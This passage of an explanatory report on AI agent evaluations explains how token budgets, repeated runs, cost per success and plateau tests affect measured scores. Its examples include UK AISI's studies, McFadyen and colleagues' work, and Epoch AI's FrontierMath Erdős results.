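- **How the runs divided the budget.** Ten million tokens can pay for one long run or ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over several runs worked best on benchmarks without a persistent workspace, such as HealthBench.
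- **The scaffold.** Its tools and its rules for compaction affect how far an agent can get with the same tokens.
- **The rules for ending and scoring a run.** These cover who could end it, how many submissions counted, what feedback the agent received, and what happened to unfinished work.

UK AISI's full statement of one of its time horizons is a good example to follow. UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in its own setup with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in its test. Because the statement includes the token budget, readers can see that a horizon measured with 50 million tokens doesn't belong on the same graph.

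Some models can be compared even when their budgets differ. Suppose a model with 2 million tokens beats one with 50 million. A cumulative success curve never falls as the budget grows, so the first model would also have won with 50 million tokens, as long as everything else was the same. If the model with the larger budget wins, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it was better or only had more tokens.

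## Choosing where to stop: cost, repeats and plateaus

An evaluator who reports a whole curve instead of one score has to pay for many long runs. Each run is affordable, at about $10 on average in UK AISI's tests and nearly $100 on a few of Irregular's hardest challenges, but together they are expensive.

According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the agent leaderboard HAL's 21,730 runs cost $40,000, or less than $2 each. At $10 per run, they would have cost about $217,000. UK AISI notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that evaluators have less time to test each model because companies release new ones so quickly.

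### Longer runs or more of them?

Suppose an evaluator has $10,000 and 50 tasks, or $200 per task. That pays for 20 runs per task at $10 each, or two at $100 each. If the agent's true success rate is p, the standard error of a rate measured over n runs (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√[p × (1 − p) / n].

If the true success rate is 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 runs and 32 with two. Two runs can only produce a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the agent solves that task.

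Averaging over tasks reduces the error. If the agent has a 30% chance on every task, the standard error of the overall score is 1.4 points with the short runs and 4.6 with the long ones. But evaluators usually want to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, and repeats can't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks. If half the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, the standard errors are about 4.7 and 5.6 points. Eighteen extra runs per task reduce the error by only about one point, which makes long runs more attractive. Repeats are more useful when a single task matters by itself, such as a simulated network attack in a risk assessment.

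Many runs also end before they reach a $100 limit, so they cost less. *EarlyEval* (2026) reduces the cost further by stopping runs whose outcome already seems clear. It trains classifiers on earlier agents' runs to predict at each step whether a new agent's run will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers stopped about 35% of runs early with 95% accuracy. This cut input tokens by 33% and changed an agent's measured score by 1.1 points on average.

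That is a good trade for a team that tests its agent every week. It is riskier in a search for new abilities, because a classifier trained on older agents may stop a run in which a newer model would have recovered.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one hard challenge, and each attempt ends when it succeeds or uses up its budget. With a large enough budget, six attempts would succeed, after spending $4, $7, $8, $9, $18 and $45, and the other four would fail at any budget.

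| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0 | $30 | – |
| $5 | 1 | $49 | $49 |
| $10 | 4 | $88 | $22 |
| $20 | 5 | $146 | $29 |
| $50 | 6 | $291 | $49 |

At $5, most of the money goes to runs that the evaluator stops just before they would have succeeded. Raising the limit to $10 adds three successes for $39, or $13 each. The next success costs another $58 and the last one $145, mostly because the four runs that never succeed also continue. The cost per success starts to rise once an additional success costs more than the current average. UK AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose on their difficult challenges.

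The minimum is useful for economic questions. A company that can try this challenge repeatedly should stop each attempt at about $10 and expect to pay about $22 per solution. But this figure soon goes out of date. MIRI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though it notes that such estimates vary widely. At that rate, $22 would fall to about 30 cents in a year.

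UK AISI also suggests, less convincingly, that the minimum can give the best estimate of capability without overspending. In the example, the agent succeeds 40% of the time at the cheapest limit and 60% of the time at $50. An attacker who stands to gain thousands of dollars would pay $145 for another success. The problem is worse when an evaluator combines several tasks, because the cheapest limit then depends mainly on the easier ones, and a task that always costs $45 to complete would count as impossible.

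The calculation should also include any paid services the agent uses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, adds charges for web searches and domain lookups to the cost of tokens, and these charges were a material part of the total for several agents. On its defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek agents used, so the agent that uses the most tokens isn't necessarily the most capable.

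### Has the curve levelled off?

An evaluator looking for the ceiling needs to know whether more spending would still raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep the curve is at its end:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap / 2)] / log₁₀(2).

Here y(cap) is the score with the full budget and y(cap / 2) is the score with half of it. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, converts the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak when it is below 1 point per tenfold increase, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

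The table applies the test to an invented curve.

| Budget (tokens) | Score | Gain from last doubling | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50.0% | – | – |
| 10 million | 52.0% | 2.0 points | 6.6 |
| 20 million | 52.8% | 0.8 points | 2.7 |
| 40 million | 53.0% | 0.2 points | 0.7 |

An evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens would conclude that the score was still rising and miss the plateau visible by 40 million.

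In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the security puzzles at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

A curve can still be steep when the last gain is small, if the last budget increase was also small. Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, but the budget grew by little more than a third. At that pace, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain between 16 and 30 million tokens was equivalent to about 1 point per tenfold increase. That is almost exactly the threshold, which probably explains why some models passed the test there and others didn't.

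The test is too sensitive for a small benchmark. On FrontierMath, each curve for one model and one kind of feedback comes from 60 runs, five on each of 12 problems. A single success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points and makes g about 5.5, so the test finds a plateau only if no run succeeds in that doubling. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of doing so. The true g is then 3.3, well above the threshold, but 55% of the time none of the 60 runs will succeed in the last doubling, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the curve has reached a plateau.

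A time limit can create a false plateau in the same way as the turn cap described earlier. Suppose an agent would score 58% with 10 million tokens and 72% with 50 million, but a two-hour limit stops every run at about 10 million. The recorded score stays at 58% with larger budgets, so at 50 million tokens g is zero and the evaluator misses a 14-point gain.

Poor compaction can have the same effect without stopping the run. If the summaries leave out what the agent has already tried, it may repeat failed approaches until it has used up its remaining tokens. To find the cause, an evaluator can log what ended each failed run and when each compaction happened. If the curve flattens just as runs start to reach the time limit, that limit is the likely cause.

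*Beyond Success Rate* gives an example of a limit hiding growth. Its researchers calculated how completed runs would have scored with smaller budgets. DeepSeek v4 Pro's score on Cybench hardly changed, but its original runs already had a low limit, so they couldn't show what a large budget would have added.

MIRI's finding that performance levels off in every release period has a different weakness. MIRI compared the ten best models at each level of token use. These may be different models at each level, so a flat line does not prove that any one model would stop improving with more tokens.

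Even a genuine slowdown can occur either because the agent's chances on each task are falling or because the remaining runs are mostly on harder tasks. Suppose that in each hour an agent has a 50% chance of solving an easy task and a 5% chance of solving a hard one. With 100 runs on each, 55 of the 200 runs (28%) succeed in the first hour, but only about 17 of the remaining 115 (15%) succeed in the third. The success rate falls because most of the remaining runs are on the hard task, even though the agent's hourly chance of solving each task stays the same.

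*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues, in discussing time horizons, that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, but repeated runs of the same task can. An evaluator deciding whether to let a particular run continue also needs evidence from repeated runs of the same task.

### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to compare one run given the whole budget with ten runs given a tenth of it each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The last column shows the total budget at which ten short runs start to do better than one long run.

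| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten do better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench (hard) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

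On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget into short runs helps only once each run gets 2.3 to 3 million tokens. The agent has to explore a repository and test its changes, and a run that ends before it has done both achieves nothing. On HealthBench, where the agent only has to write a reply, about 2,300 tokens per run are enough.

Counting any success makes short runs look very good. If a long run succeeds half the time, ten independent short runs match it when each succeeds only 6.7% of the time, because

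1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 50%.

In practice, someone has to pick out the correct answer. That is easy when a program can check it, but the largest gains are on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a user often couldn't tell which answer is correct. For example, a patient with ten different pieces of medical advice may be no better off than one with a single piece.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did better with one long run. The average gain from splitting on that benchmark amounts to two extra solved problems across all six models, so it could easily be due to chance.

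*When Agents Slow Down* finds that agents improve quickly at first, but that one long run eventually does worse than independent attempts with the same tokens. The paper's Elo ratings lead to a simple rule for when to start again. Let R(t) be the rating of a single run of t tokens. A total budget of B tokens pays for B/t such runs, and ten times as many attempts add 400 points, so the best of them has a rating of about

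R(t) + 400 × log₁₀(B / t).

Longer runs raise the first term and lower the second. The total is highest at the length where a tenfold longer run would gain exactly 400 points. The agent should continue until it reaches that length, after which a fresh attempt is a better use of the tokens. This assumes that there is a way to identify the best attempt.

In EdgeBench, one continuous 12-hour run beat the best of six two-hour attempts, so restarting after two hours was probably too early on those tasks.

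### Two problems solved, or five

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for both a fixed budget and a more open-ended search. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and none was known to be settled as of August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

In the official test, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Of five models, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, solving two at a cost of $218 and $247.

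Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different setups. Counting the official attempts, Astra solved five problems in total.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official test. The cost per solved problem therefore rose from about $10,000 to $44,000, and the three additional problems cost about $67,000 each. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Much of the rest went to 172 attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Epoch AI could not have known in advance which problems would be worth the money.

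Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, which suggests that longer runs helped. But Astra solved two of the three problems only once each in three attempts, so repeated attempts may also have helped. Budgets, setups and the number of attempts all varied, so these effects can't be separated. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic test of both longer and repeated attempts in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

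They also describe a mistake in how the official test measured spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the scaffold used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. (The $20,000 total seems to count only the first $300 of each.)

Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by accepting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded the $405 solution to problem 1. This is sensible, but it can't recreate a real $300 limit. The agent could check its budget with a tool, which still showed about $140 left when the agent had spent $300. The agent might have worked differently if the tool had shown that its money was running out.

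A failed attempt may also have contained the right idea, because the $300 has to pay for writing the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than the mathematics. An OpenAI model's earlier disproof of another Erdős conjecture was 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a result that nobody had added to Lean's library.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. At least five of the 17 were among the 56 problems on which Astra had repeatedly failed. Epoch AI rightly keeps outside solutions separate from its scores, but they show that even 172 failures were a poor guide to which problems could be solved.

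Epoch AI divides its budget differently for another set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, giving each problem four runs of one million output tokens each (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Four runs give some idea of how reliably a model solves a problem, which a single $300 attempt can't.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Evaluators could avoid much of this cost if short runs predicted the results of long ones. The simplest method is to extend the curve of score against budget. On UK AISI's security tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so an evaluator could project that trend beyond the largest budget tested.

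Extrapolating from early gains can overestimate later scores, even over a few hours. In EdgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose by 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4, to 45.7. If it had kept gaining 6.7 points with each doubling of time, it would have reached 56.3 by hour 12, but it reached only 51.3.

Individual runs are harder to predict than averages. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the first 5 to 20% of a research agent's run. On 47 tasks, none predicted the score better than assuming it would not change. An agent's best score often stays flat for a long time and then jumps, and the models predicted gains that did not happen.

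The models made more useful forecasts when given several runs of each task together. They could then rank tasks by how much room for improvement remained, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking improved as the number of runs rose from two to eight. Short trial runs may therefore help an evaluator choose which tasks to run for longer, even if they can't predict the final scores.

UK AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs. It is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. It isn't yet clear whether a budget chosen for one model would be high enough for the next, because newer models have tended to benefit from larger budgets.

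Reach also depends on the number of repeats, because a task counts only if the model solves it in at least two runs. If the model's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs and a 93% chance in 20. With few runs, reach could seem to plateau because the evaluator missed tasks the model can sometimes solve.

While these methods remain untested, evaluators can spend part of their money checking the forecast. In the example with $10,000 and 50 tasks, twenty runs with a limit of $100 each would cost at most $2,000. The other $8,000 would pay for 16 runs per task at $10 each, and the standard error for a single task would rise only from about 10 points to 11.5.
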